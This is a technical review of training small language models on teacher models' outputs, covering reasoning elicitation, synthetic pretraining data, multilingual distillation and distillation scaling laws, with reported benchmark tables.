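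Muennighoff and colleagues judged only 53.6% of their training answers correct. Training on all 59,000 examples gave an AIME score of 53.3, one more problem solved than training on 1,000 of them. They suggest that pretraining on trillions of tokens had already exposed the student to a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. They also raised the AIME score to 56.7 without further training, using software that added the word "Wait" when the student tried to stop reasoning, up to six times.

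Ye and colleagues tested the idea by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same size and architecture as the newer model, but its pretraining data was weaker in maths and code. It scored only 10.0 on AIME 2024, against 57.1 for the newer model. The comparison includes only final scores, so we can't tell how much the older model improved, but the examples clearly didn't make up for its weaker pretraining.

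### What a thousand examples don't reach

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, sorted the AIME 2024 problems into four levels of difficulty. On medium problems, the untrained Qwen model averaged about 10%, while students trained on about 1,000 long reasoning traces from any branch of maths averaged about 90%. On hard problems, the same students scored only about 25%. More data helped, but each doubling added less, and accuracy levelled off at about 65% even with a million traces. On the hardest problems, every model did poorly.

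The jump on medium problems looks like elicitation, while the slow climb on hard ones looks more like learning. But the researchers set the difficulty levels based on how such models scored, including the s1 and LIMO students, so part of the jump follows from the definition of "medium".

Their analysis of individual problems is more informative. They split one hard geometry problem into four steps and had each model try each step eight times. A later version of the s1 student, trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, succeeded 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all four right is

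$$1 \times 1 \times 0.875 \times 0.375 \approx 0.33$$

and the student solved the whole problem 37.5% of the time. QwQ-32B, which had much more training, managed the last step 87.5% of the time. The small dataset had given the student a workable approach but not the reliability to carry it through. Given several attempts, such students could solve about as many AIME 2024 problems at least once as DeepSeek-R1.

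The two groups disagree about how much the choice of examples matters. Muennighoff and colleagues' student scored 36.7 with 1,000 random examples and 50.0 with the selected ones, a difference of only four problems. Sun and colleagues found that selection made a difference of about one point. They used DeepSeek-R1's traces, which worked better than Gemini's in their tests, so selection may matter less when the traces are good.

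Another possibility is that the student had seen the test questions in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that in a similar test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the same model reproduced the rest exactly for 0.7%. If a student had partly memorised the answers, a thousand traces might help it retrieve them.

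AIME 2025 is a fairer test because the contest took place after the release of Qwen2.5. On the leaderboard in *MathArena* (2025), the later s1 student scored 50.0 and LIMO 49.2, close to the 53.3 of a Gemini reasoning model. Memorised questions therefore can't explain most of these scores, although the leaderboard's organisers found that problems similar to some of the questions were already online. The leaderboard doesn't include the 32B model without this training, so it's uncertain how much the training helped on new problems.

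### What the untrained model can do without a teacher

If an ability is present but rarely used, more attempts should bring it out. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from the original Qwen model and took the most common one, but it still did worse than the trained student. A majority vote can miss a correct answer that appears only occasionally, so this is evidence against only the simplest version of the idea that training brings out existing abilities.

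Wen and colleagues, whose GPT-4o labels appeared earlier, had pretrained models label their own fine-tuning data. Their method starts with a few random labels and searches for a set in which the model can predict each label from the others and no labels contradict each other. For example, two different answers to a sum can't both be labelled correct. A model fine-tuned on the resulting labels matched one trained on gold labels at judging maths solutions and the truth of claims, so the ability to judge was already there, even though prompting the same pretrained models often did no better than guessing. On the truth of claims, the method worked better for a 70B model than for an 8B one, as we'd expect if it depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

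Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to turn untrained models into reasoning models by steering them:

1. They sorted the sentences of a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result.
2. For each kind, they found a vector that pushes the untrained model towards that step when added to its internal activations.
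3. The untrained model then solved maths problems. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the software added the vector for the step that the reasoning model was taking.

If the steered model does nearly as well as the reasoning model, the untrained model could already carry out the reasoning steps and mainly needed to learn when to use them. The table shows how much of the gap between the untrained model and the reasoning model steering closed, averaged over three maths tests. The distilled models are students trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

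| Size | Trained by reinforcement learning | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 95% | – |
| 1.5B | 81% | −2% |
| 7–8B | 62% | −3% |
| 14B | – | 19% |
| 32B | 68% | 20% |

The averages are 76% for reinforcement learning and about 8% for distillation. The paper's figure of 11% seems to include QwQ-32B, which trained on demonstrations first and then by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while teacher text changes the steps themselves. They acknowledge that the low figure for distillation could instead mean that their search failed to find the right vectors.

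This is consistent with s1 and LIMO, because DeepSeek's students trained on about 800,000 examples. A thousand traces may be enough to get a model to use steps it already knows, while 800,000 may also teach it new ones. None of these studies applied the steering test to a student trained on only a thousand traces.

Some changes fall between learning and elicitation. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a vector, computed from a base model's activations, that makes the reasoning-finetuned version of the model go back and reconsider. Adding the same vector to the base model does not have this effect. Finetuning connected a representation the base model already had to this behaviour.

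### Invented facts and new skills

Natural tasks can't settle the question completely, because nobody can list everything a pretrained model knows. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, avoided this problem by using invented facts, each a table that assigns a random digit to every pair of digits. Since the tables follow no rule, a student can only memorise them.

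They trained a student on 20 tables and on problems that apply them in a chain. They withheld five more tables and all problems with branches, such as $(a \circ b) \circ (c \circ d)$, which require keeping one result while computing the other. Copies of the student were then trained further on either the withheld tables or branching problems, and served as teachers.

The share of questions about withheld tables that students answered correctly depended on the direction of the KL divergence:

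| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own text, reverse KL | 11% | 33% |
| Student's own text, forward KL | 54% | 94% |
| Teacher's text, forward KL | 54% | 93% |

The untrained Qwen student got almost none of these right, so the students in the last two rows learned facts that no prompt could have elicited. Reverse KL barely corrects a token that the student almost never writes, and the right digit is often such a token when the student doesn't know the table. Forward KL on the teacher's text is closest to ordinary training on that text. It also gives the student the teacher's full probabilities, but these add little when the teacher is nearly certain of its answers.

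Students learned to solve branching problems under either KL direction. With reverse KL, the average across four models was 79% on arrangements of branches that appeared in no model's training, compared with 0.7% when the teacher had no extra skill. This is weaker evidence of new learning than the tables are, because pretrained models have seen plenty of arithmetic with brackets, and training may have brought out an ability they already had.

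Tang and Yang found a similar pattern with real questions, using only reverse KL. A 4B student's score on 809 questions about events and facts from 2026 fell from 11.3% to 9.6%, although its teacher scored 84.6%. On competition maths, the student's score rose from 17.4% to 23.9%, with a teacher that scored 43.8%.

### Students that start from random parameters

A model with random parameters has no abilities to elicit, so whatever it can do after training came from the training text. In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained from scratch on these stories, wrote several fluent and consistent paragraphs. Models more than ten times as large, trained on ordinary text, often became incoherent after a few words.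 The small models could write only simple stories, so the experiment shows that a model can learn grammar and basic coherence from teacher text, but it provides little evidence about broader ability.

Microsoft's Phi models applied the idea to more useful skills. The first, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained in 2023 on about 7 billion tokens. Roughly one billion of these were textbook-style explanations written by GPT-3.5, and most of the rest were filtered code from the web. Phi-1 solved 29% of the HumanEval programming problems after pretraining and 50.6% after fine-tuning on a small set of synthetic exercises. Because people wrote most of its pretraining text, GPT-3.5's text can't account for all of its ability.

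By late 2024, the share was much larger. In the data for Phi-4, a 14B model, about 40% of the tokens were synthetic and another 15% were web pages that a model had rewritten. Microsoft also trained an experimental 13B model only on synthetic text. That model did well on reasoning tests but fell far behind on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. This fits the earlier finding that students learn facts poorly from a larger model's text.

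Most recent work has the teacher rewrite web pages rather than write from nothing, which keeps the facts and variety of the original. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). At large data budgets, models trained on about one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as models trained on web text alone, with one-fifth to one-tenth of the training. Models trained only on textbook-style synthetic text did worse in many areas than models trained on web text. A rewriting model of about 8B parameters was often as good as a larger one, which suggests that the benefit comes more from clearer presentation than from what the teacher knows.

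*BeyondWeb*, a 2025 study by the data company DatologyAI, reports that models trained up to 7.7 times as fast on its rewritten text as on open web data, and that a 3B model trained on this text beat an 8B model trained on the same amount of an older synthetic dataset. DatologyAI sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in favourable comparisons. The approach has since spread to large models. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity Large, which the company Arcee trained on 17 trillion tokens and released in early 2026.

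### Adding facts by rewriting documents

Developers can use the same technique to teach a pretrained model the contents of a small set of documents. Continuing pretraining on the documents themselves usually works badly, because each fact appears only once or twice and in one wording. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (2024), Zitong Yang, Neil Band and colleagues had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each document and then write many passages about how pairs of them are related. This turned 1.3 million tokens of articles and stories into 455 million.

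They trained Llama 3 8B on this text and tested it on multiple-choice questions about the documents, without showing it the documents:

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Original documents | 38.2% |
| Paraphrases of the documents | 43.1% |
| Passages about related pairs | 56.2% |

Training on the teacher's text gave the student 80% of the gain it got from looking up passages in the documents while answering. This is hard to explain as the student showing what it could already do, since training on the original documents didn't help at all. The facts came from the documents, and the teacher added explanations and repetition, so a student can learn things this way that its teacher would not have known without the documents.

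### Students that outscore their teachers

Several factors, often acting together, can help a student outperform its teacher, which it could never do by copying alone.

A teacher's random errors can average out in training. If the teacher mislabels 20% of examples without any pattern, the student can't learn to predict the mistakes, so it mostly learns the rule behind the right labels. That may be why, in the experiment on medical papers described earlier, a student trained on all of its teacher's labels scored slightly higher than the teacher. Filtering the labels widened the student's lead. Neither averaging nor filtering helps much when the teacher makes the same mistake every time.

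The student may also know things the teacher doesn't, or the teacher may supply more than answers. *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where we can examine these causes separately, in which a 3B Llama student learned from an 8B Llama teacher. GSM-Plus contains altered versions of the GSM8K questions.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | MMLU-Pro |
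|---|---|---|---|
| Student, untrained, with examples in its prompt | 72.5 | 45.5 | 29.6 |
| Trained on teacher text | 79.8 | 62.9 | 31.8 |
| Trained on filtered teacher text | 79.9 | 62.9 | 34.5 |
| Trained on rewards only | 80.4 | 64.2 | 36.1 |
| Filtered text, then rewards | 83.0 | 64.2 | 40.0 |
| Teacher | 81.0 | 68.2 | 39.9 |

Training on teacher text alone left the student just below its teacher on GSM8K, and filtering added almost nothing. The further gain came from rewards based on the teacher's most consistent answers. The teacher answered each question many times, and the researchers kept an answer if more than 70% of the attempts agreed on it. The student then made its own attempts. A second model learned to rate them by whether they matched the agreed answer, and reinforcement learning made the higher-rated ones more likely. Like the majority votes described earlier, the agreed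 answers were probably more reliable than the teacher's typical answer, so the student was learning from a better source.

The student also started only 8.5 points behind the 8B teacher, so it didn't need to gain much to overtake it. With a 70B teacher that scored 93.2, the same student reached 82.6, slightly less than with the 8B teacher. This suggests that the student's own limit was about 83, and that it beat the 8B teacher because that teacher scored below this limit.

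The student's lead is small. GSM8K's standard test has 1,319 questions, so each score has a standard error of about one point, and a two-point lead could be chance. The student led by 0.1 points on MMLU-Pro and was still four points behind on GSM-Plus.

Phi-4 has a larger and more uneven lead. Its main teacher was GPT-4o:

| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 80.4 | 74.6 |
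| HumanEval (programming) | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 also beat GPT-4o on the American maths contests of November 2024, which took place after Microsoft had collected the training data, so it is unlikely to have won by memorising the questions. Unlike the Llama student, Phi-4 had no earlier pretraining to draw on, but nearly half of its data was web text, code, books and other material that GPT-4o hadn't written or rewritten. Microsoft also filtered the synthetic answers, using majority votes for questions and tests for code, and trained the model further to prefer the better of two continuations. Because all of this went into one model, we can't tell from the scores how much each part contributed. Phi-4's lead is confined to reasoning, since GPT-4o answered thirteen times as many of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly.

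## How well does it work in languages other than English?

Training on teacher text has improved small models in most of the languages researchers have tried. It usually helps most in languages where the student started weak, provided the teacher can write them well.

Other languages are a harder test than English, partly because the teacher is weaker in them. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, asked models the same medical exam questions in both languages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B got 64.3% right in English and 56.9% in Swedish when it answered directly. With reasoning, the gap shrank to 1.4 points.

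Tokenizers tend to split less common languages into more pieces, so generating and training on the same text takes more computation. Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026), in *Kakugo*, had a teacher model translate English conversations into 54 languages. They kept translations with up to 25 times as many tokens as the original, because they expected some correct ones to be very long. Human labels are also scarcest in less common languages, so there is often little to compare the teacher's text with.

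None of the studies below compares all three training routes in the same language. Some compare teacher text with gold labels, and one compares it with logit matching. *Kakugo*, which covers the most languages, makes neither comparison.

### Classification with generated examples

An early approach was to generate examples in English and translate them. *Boosting Zero-Shot Crosslingual Performance using LLM-Based Augmentations with Effective Data Selection* (Fazili, Agrawal and Jyothi, 2024) used a 13B Llama 2 model to write labelled English texts and a translation system to translate them into Hindi, Marathi, Urdu or Swahili. It then fine-tuned XLM-R, a 561M-parameter model pretrained on many languages. Across five tests, XLM-R averaged 58.9% when trained on the generated examples, 61.9% on translated English gold-label examples, and 65.2% on a mixture of the two.

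The generated examples had an advantage when the gold ones came from a different kind of text. On Hindi product reviews, the generated examples scored 59.4% and the gold ones 57.9%, probably because the prompt had described the target domain. The study had no gold training labels in the target languages, so it couldn't test how well those would have worked.

*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2026) used a 70B Llama 3 model to write examples directly in 11 languages. Small models trained on a few hundred of these examples classified text better than the 70B model did. A fine-tuned XLM-R beat it by an average of 13 points in less-resourced languages such as Welsh and Telugu, and by 5 or 6 points in English and German. XLM-R did not beat the 70B model on sentiment, a common task that large models already do well.

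These leads probably overstate what the students gained from the teacher. The 70B model had ten human-labelled examples in its prompt when it wrote the training examples, but none when it acted as the classifier. The students could therefore have learned information about the labels that the teacher didn't have when it was tested.

The same study also compared generated examples with human-labelled ones. The two gave similar results when there were very few examples. As the number grew, the human-labelled examples gave better results because the generated ones were less varied.

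### Kakugo: 54 languages for under $50 each

Devine and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, wanted a method that needs only the name of a language. Their teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, and their student was IBM's Granite 4 Micro, which has about 3 billion parameters. The training data came from four sources:

- **Topics.** The teacher expanded 16 seed subjects, half of them specific to the language's speakers, into a large list and wrote prompts about each.
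- **Scenarios.** The teacher imagined situations in which someone might use an AI assistant and wrote prompts for them.
- **Web text.** The teacher read up to 10,000 real web pages in the language and wrote requests to translate, summarise or answer questions about them.
- **Translation.** The teacher translated up to 15,000 English conversations.

The teacher then answered the prompts from the first three sources, and the team kept the teacher's reasoning traces. This produced 34,000 to 50,000 examples per language. At the prices the team quotes, generating 50 million tokens costs $30 and five hours of training costs $6.50, so even the most expensive languages cost less than $50.

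The table gives averages over the languages each test covers. The translation scores use chrF++, which measures how many short character and word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

| Test | Languages | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 34 | 40 | 50 | 9.9 |
| General knowledge (GlobalMMLU) | 10 | 33 | 35 | 1.9 |
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 53 | 67 | 76 | 8.8 |
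| Translation into English (FLORES) | 54 | 38 | 46 | 8.5 |
| Translation from English (FLORES) | 54 | 17 | 30 | 13.1 |

The students improved most at writing the language and least at recalling knowledge. GlobalMMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and the trained students still scored only 10 points higher. This fits the earlier evidence that facts transfer poorly through text.

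Devine and colleagues don't report the teacher's scores on these tests, so we can't calculate how much of the gap between student and teacher the training closed. The tests also barely measure knowledge of local culture. In a separate check, native speakers of Galician, Javanese and Yoruba compared answers to 80 conversational prompts without knowing which model wrote them, and mostly preferred the trained student's. The three speakers co-wrote the paper.

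#### Which data helped

For 14 of the languages, the team trained students on each source separately, with the same number of tokens each time. These are the average scores:

| Training data | Reading | Knowledge | Topics | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 33.7 | 66.5 | 37.6 | 20.0 |
| Topic prompts | 39.8 | 34.4 | 65.6 | 29.9 | 18.5 |
| Scenario prompts | 39.4 | 34.1 | 64.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 |
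| Web-text prompts | 43.1 | 33.5 | 67.1 | 36.3 | 18.1 |
| Translated conversations | 41.6 | 34.0 | 62.2 | 32.8 | 18.3 |
| All four, with reasoning | 41.7 | 33.5 | 65.6 | 38.3 | 18.2 |
| All four, with reasoning, no token limit | 48.8 | 35.3 | 74.9 | 44.9 | 30.7 |

Prompts based on real web text were the best single source for the reading and topic tests, which fits the earlier finding that real inputs beat invented ones. But none of the token-limited sets made much difference, and all made translation from English slightly worse. These sets averaged 6.5 million tokens per language, while the full sets had 23 to 77 million.

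The amount of training data therefore seems to matter more here than it did in s1 and LIMO, probably because Granite could barely write many of these languages at the start. The tokenizer adds to the problem because it splits some languages into many pieces, so the same number of tokens holds less text.

Replacing some of the target-language text with reasoning traces didn't consistently help, and adding traces on top of it gave only small gains. All the tests ran with the student's reasoning switched off, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

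#### Where the untrained model stayed ahead

The trained student beat the untrained one on every available test in 44 of the 54 languages. It lost or tied on most tests in Telugu, Bengali, South Azerbaijani and Chuvash, and on half the tests in Najdi Arabic and Tibetan.

Granite was already good at Telugu and Bengali, scoring 61.0% and 64.5% on reading comprehension before training. The failures in Chuvash look different. The untrained student scored only 7.2 for translating into Chuvash, and training lowered that to 3.1, perhaps because the teacher writes Chuvash badly. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't work for a language the teacher doesn't know.

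In general, students that started out weaker gained more. On topic classification, the correlation between starting score and gain was −0.86, though students that started near the maximum score had little room to improve. Reading comprehension showed no such pattern (a correlation of 0.04), partly because some of the weakest students, including those for Tibetan and Tigrinya, gained almost nothing.

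### Choosing a teacher for another language

Devine and colleagues used only one teacher. Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, compared ten teachers in Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese. Each teacher wrote about 10,500 examples per language, which the researchers used to fine-tune a 7B OLMo 3 student.

Each teacher's score gives equal weight to the quality of its text and the student's test results. Text quality covers how varied the prompts and answers are, how predictable the answers are to the untrained student, and how a judge model rates them. A score of zero is average.

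| Teacher | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 0.73 |
| Aya Expanse | 32B | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12B | 0.60 |
| Command A | 104B | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | Not published | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | −0.36 |

The two remaining teachers, small IBM Granite models, scored about 0.3. The largest teacher came fourth, and a 4B model beat a 70B one. Neither a teacher's size nor its scores on multilingual benchmarks significantly predicted how well it taught.

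Miranda and colleagues also recommend choosing a teacher from the student's own model family when nothing better is known. Of the four student families they tried, the matching teacher ranked in the top two for Gemma, Qwen and OLMo but did poorly for Llama, whose models were weak teachers for every student. However, part of this advantage comes from the score itself, which favors text that is more predictable to the student, as text from the same family usually is.

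They tested their advice on Tagalog with FilBench, a benchmark not used in the scoring. Each student was a Gemma 3 4B model trained on 10,000 examples. The student trained on publicly available Tagalog data scored 47.2, the one taught by GPT-4o mini scored 47.7, and the one taught by Gemma 3 27B scored 49.5. Most of the public data was translated by a model, so it isn't a clean substitute for human-written examples.

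The gain from switching to Gemma may come mostly from its better Tagalog rather than its model family. A native speaker on the team rated 50 examples from each teacher on a five-point scale without knowing which model wrote them. Gemma's Tagalog averaged 4.1 for fluency, and GPT-4o mini's averaged 2.8.

The best way to create the data also varied by language. In German, having the teacher invent both the prompt and the answer usually worked best. In Indonesian, having the teacher translate English prompts and then answer them worked better than having it invent prompts for all three teachers, though the difference was negligible for one. In Arabic, translation worked better for two of the three. Having the teacher answer existing prompts in the language was sometimes better still and sometimes much worse, depending on the teacher.

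Translation quality matters. When a small dedicated translation model translated the prompts and Gemma only answered them, the average score fell from 1.36 to 0.80.

Teachers did better in languages that make up more of the web, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but this covers only six languages. If the pattern holds more widely, the languages that most need teacher text will get the lowest-quality text.

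### Small translation models

Translation allows a direct comparison with logit matching. Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, trained 65M-parameter students from scratch using NLLB-200, a 1.3B-parameter model that translates between 200 languages. Each student translates in one direction between a single pair of languages.

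Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues gave the student ten translations of each sentence, rather than the one beam-search translation that Kim and Rush used. The ten were either the translations that beam search ranked highest or random samples. For the random samples, they drew each word from the teacher's most likely next words, up to a combined probability of 0.7. The table gives chrF++ scores after training on 100,000 source sentences.

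| Training | English to Swahili | English to Bambara | Swahili to English | Bambara to Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 52.4 | 27.8 | 47.5 | 8.7 |
| One translation, with logit matching | 55.4 | 4.8 | 48.9 | 5.1 |
| Ten top-ranked translations | 56.9 | 12.6 | 50.7 | 20.4 |
| Ten sampled translations | 57.4 | 30.1 | 52.7 | 30.9 |
| (Teacher) | 59.2 | 30.9 | 63.5 | 35.6 |

Logit matching helped for languages the teacher translates well but failed for Bambara, a West African language the teacher translates badly. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues think the teacher's probabilities for Bambara are spread too thinly over the vocabulary to be a useful target. Sampling only from the most likely words avoids that problem. In the earlier web-text experiments, this kind of cutoff worked worse than full probabilities, so whether it helps probably depends on how useful the teacher's less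 likely options are.

The comparison slightly favours the sampled translations, because the student trained on them had ten times as much text. The researchers didn't try logit matching on all ten translations or train a student on human translations.

The sampled translations were individually worse than the top-ranked ones. From English to Swahili, the teacher scored 51.3 when it sampled its translations and 59.2 when it used the top-ranked ones. The samples helped the student because they were varied. Training on only the best of the ten samples worked no better than training on one picked at random.

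Sampling can also partly make up for a shortage of source text. From English to Swahili, training on ten sampled translations of each of 100,000 sentences gave nearly the same score (57.4) as training on one translation each of a million sentences (57.8). From Swahili to English, the sampled translations gave a lower score (52.7 against 55.8). The students scored well below the teacher when translating into English, probably because 100,000 sentences contain too little of the English that NLLB learned from many languages.

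### Adapting the teacher to the language

If the teacher is the weak point, one remedy is to improve it before training the student. Gurgurov, Gregor and colleagues (2025) tried this with Maltese, Slovak and Swahili in *On Multilingual Encoder Language Model Compression for Low-Resource Languages*. They used encoder models, which analyse text but don't write it, so their students learned to match the teacher's output scores instead of training on its text. A teacher trained further on text in the target language produced better students than the original multilingual one.

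One adapted teacher with 279M parameters averaged 86.5 on four tasks, including topic classification and spotting names. A student compressed to 35M parameters averaged 83.3, still above the unadapted 279M model's 81.2. All the models learned the tasks from gold labels.

Most of the student's ability came from the teacher's parameters. The student started as a copy of some of the teacher's layers, and training it without the teacher's scores gave only slightly worse results. Compression hurt performance most in Maltese, which had the least text for adapting the teacher, and least in Slovak, which had the most. This hints that the teacher's strength explains the difference, but three languages are too few to establish it.

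### Does reasoning learned in English carry over?

English has by far the most reasoning data, so it would help if a student could learn to reason in English and then use the skill in other languages. Molavi and colleagues tested this on Swedish medical questions with two students, LFM2.5-1.2B and EuroLLM-1.7B. EuroLLM's pretraining deliberately included Swedish and other European languages.

They compared training on the gold answer alone with training on solutions written mainly by GPT-OSS-120B. They used the gold answers to discard wrong solutions. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly, and guessing would score about 21%:

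| Training data | LFM2.5: English | LFM2.5: Swedish | EuroLLM: English | EuroLLM: Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 23.5 | 17.5 | 23.5 |
| Gold answers, both languages | 33.2 | 30.7 | 31.6 | 29.4 |
| Teacher solutions, English questions | 49.0 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 39.4 |
| Teacher solutions, Swedish questions | 50.1 | 49.8 | 44.3 | 44.5 |
| Teacher solutions, both | 50.5 | 52.0 | 41.9 | 44.5 |

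Whether English training carried over to Swedish depended on the student model. EuroLLM gained 16 points in Swedish from training on English solutions alone. LFM2.5 got worse in Swedish because it kept reasoning until it reached the length limit on more than half of the questions. Adding Swedish questions to its training fixed this and also raised its English score.

In Swedish, the best LFM2.5 student closed 61% of the gap to GPT-OSS-120B's score with reasoning. On the 840 hardest questions, however, it scored 21.9%, about the same as before training.

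Training on gold answers alone helped much less, adding at most 9.4 points in Swedish for either student. The teacher data contained about four times as many examples, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The result held on 3,172 exam questions originally written in Swedish. LFM2.5 rose from 21.3% to 64.8% with teacher solutions, while no student trained on gold answers exceeded 28.3%. Those questions are public, so the teacher or students may have seen them in pretraining. The study didn't test logit matching.

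GPT-OSS-120B reasons in English even when the question is in Swedish, and the students learned to do the same. When Molavi and colleagues had the teacher rewrite its reasoning in Swedish, both students scored about 5.5 points lower on Swedish questions. Some of that loss may come from the rewriting. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes reason better in the question's language, so English may not be the best choice for every language or model.

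*On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (2026) found that on-policy distillation using only English maths questions also raised scores in Korean and Japanese. But the student models often wrote their solutions to Korean and Japanese questions in English. Students that also trained on Korean and Japanese questions replied in the language of the question much more often, an improvement that a test checking only the final number would miss.

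Developers can control the language a model reasons in. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026), which targets 17 African languages, inserts a phrase in the target language immediately after the marker that opens the model's reasoning. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes a model that reasoned in Japanese on every test, even when the instructions were in English. To achieve this, its developers had to add continued pretraining and an initial stage of reinforcement learning with a more lenient reward.

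## How do the sizes of teacher and student change the result?

Miranda and colleagues found that a teacher's size did not significantly predict how well it taught in other languages. Their teachers also differed in training data and style, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of size. Pretraining experiments can isolate it, because the researchers train every model themselves and change one thing at a time. Nearly all of these experiments use logit matching, so their results may not hold for students trained on text the teacher wrote.

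### A formula for the student's loss

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. For ordinary pretraining, a common form is

$$L(N,D)=E+\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results.

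Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, extended this to logit matching. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. The formula they fitted is

$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

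Here $L_S$ is the distilled student's loss, $L_T$ is the teacher's, and $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens. $N_S$ and $D_S$ are the student's size and training tokens, and the remaining letters are fitted constants.

The student's loss equals the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The penalty shrinks when the student is larger or trains on more tokens. It grows as the teacher improves, at a rate that depends on which model is the stronger learner.

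A simplified example with invented constants shows the consequence. Suppose the penalty for a particular student is $13/L_T^4$:

| Teacher's loss | Penalty | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.28 | 2.88 |
| 2.2 | 0.55 | 2.75 |
| 2.0 | 0.81 | 2.81 |

Improving the teacher from 2.6 to 2.2 helps the student, but improving it further to 2.0 hurts. Researchers call this the capacity gap. In the real experiments, the KL divergence between teacher and student rose as the teacher improved, so stronger teachers were harder for the student to copy.

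The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data affected the result only through the teacher's loss, so a small, well-trained teacher was as good as a larger one with the same loss. The larger the student, the stronger its best teacher was.

Busbridge and colleagues also worked out when distillation saves compute. With a modest number of training tokens, a distilled student could beat one trained on text alone, but this advantage disappeared once there was enough data. If a developer needs only one student and would have to train the teacher first, ordinary pretraining is a better use of compute. Distillation makes sense when a teacher already exists or will have other uses.

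### Is there an ideal ratio?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, proposed the rule that the best teacher is about 2.5 times the student's size. They pruned GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8B parameters to make students of various sizes, then trained each student on web text and on the output probabilities of the model it was pruned from.

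They tested the rule at a larger scale by making 3B students from three sizes of Llama 2:

| Teacher | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school maths) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 28.5 | 8.1 | 11.0 |
| 13B | 26.8 | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| 70B | 26.9 | 3.6 | 7.3 |

The 7B teacher, which is closest to the recommended ratio, produced the best student. But each student started as a pruned copy of its own teacher. Pruning from 70B to 3B removes about 96% of the parameters, compared with 57% from 7B, so pruning damage probably explains some of the decline. All three students also scored close to 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing on its four-option questions.

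Busbridge and colleagues' formula gives a fixed ratio if developers increase every teacher's training data in proportion to its size, but not if some teachers train for much longer than others.

### Small teachers and larger students

A teacher can help even if it is smaller than the student. Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four model sizes and six amounts of training text, in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*. Each then taught a 1.7B student during pretraining on 50 billion tokens. The student's loss was a weighted sum of the ordinary next-token loss and the logit-matching loss.

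The table gives the improvement in the student's perplexity on 11 collections of text unlike its training data, relative to a student without a teacher.

| Teacher's size | Teacher trained on 30B tokens | On 50B tokens | On 300B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | −0.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| 1.7B | 1.5% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
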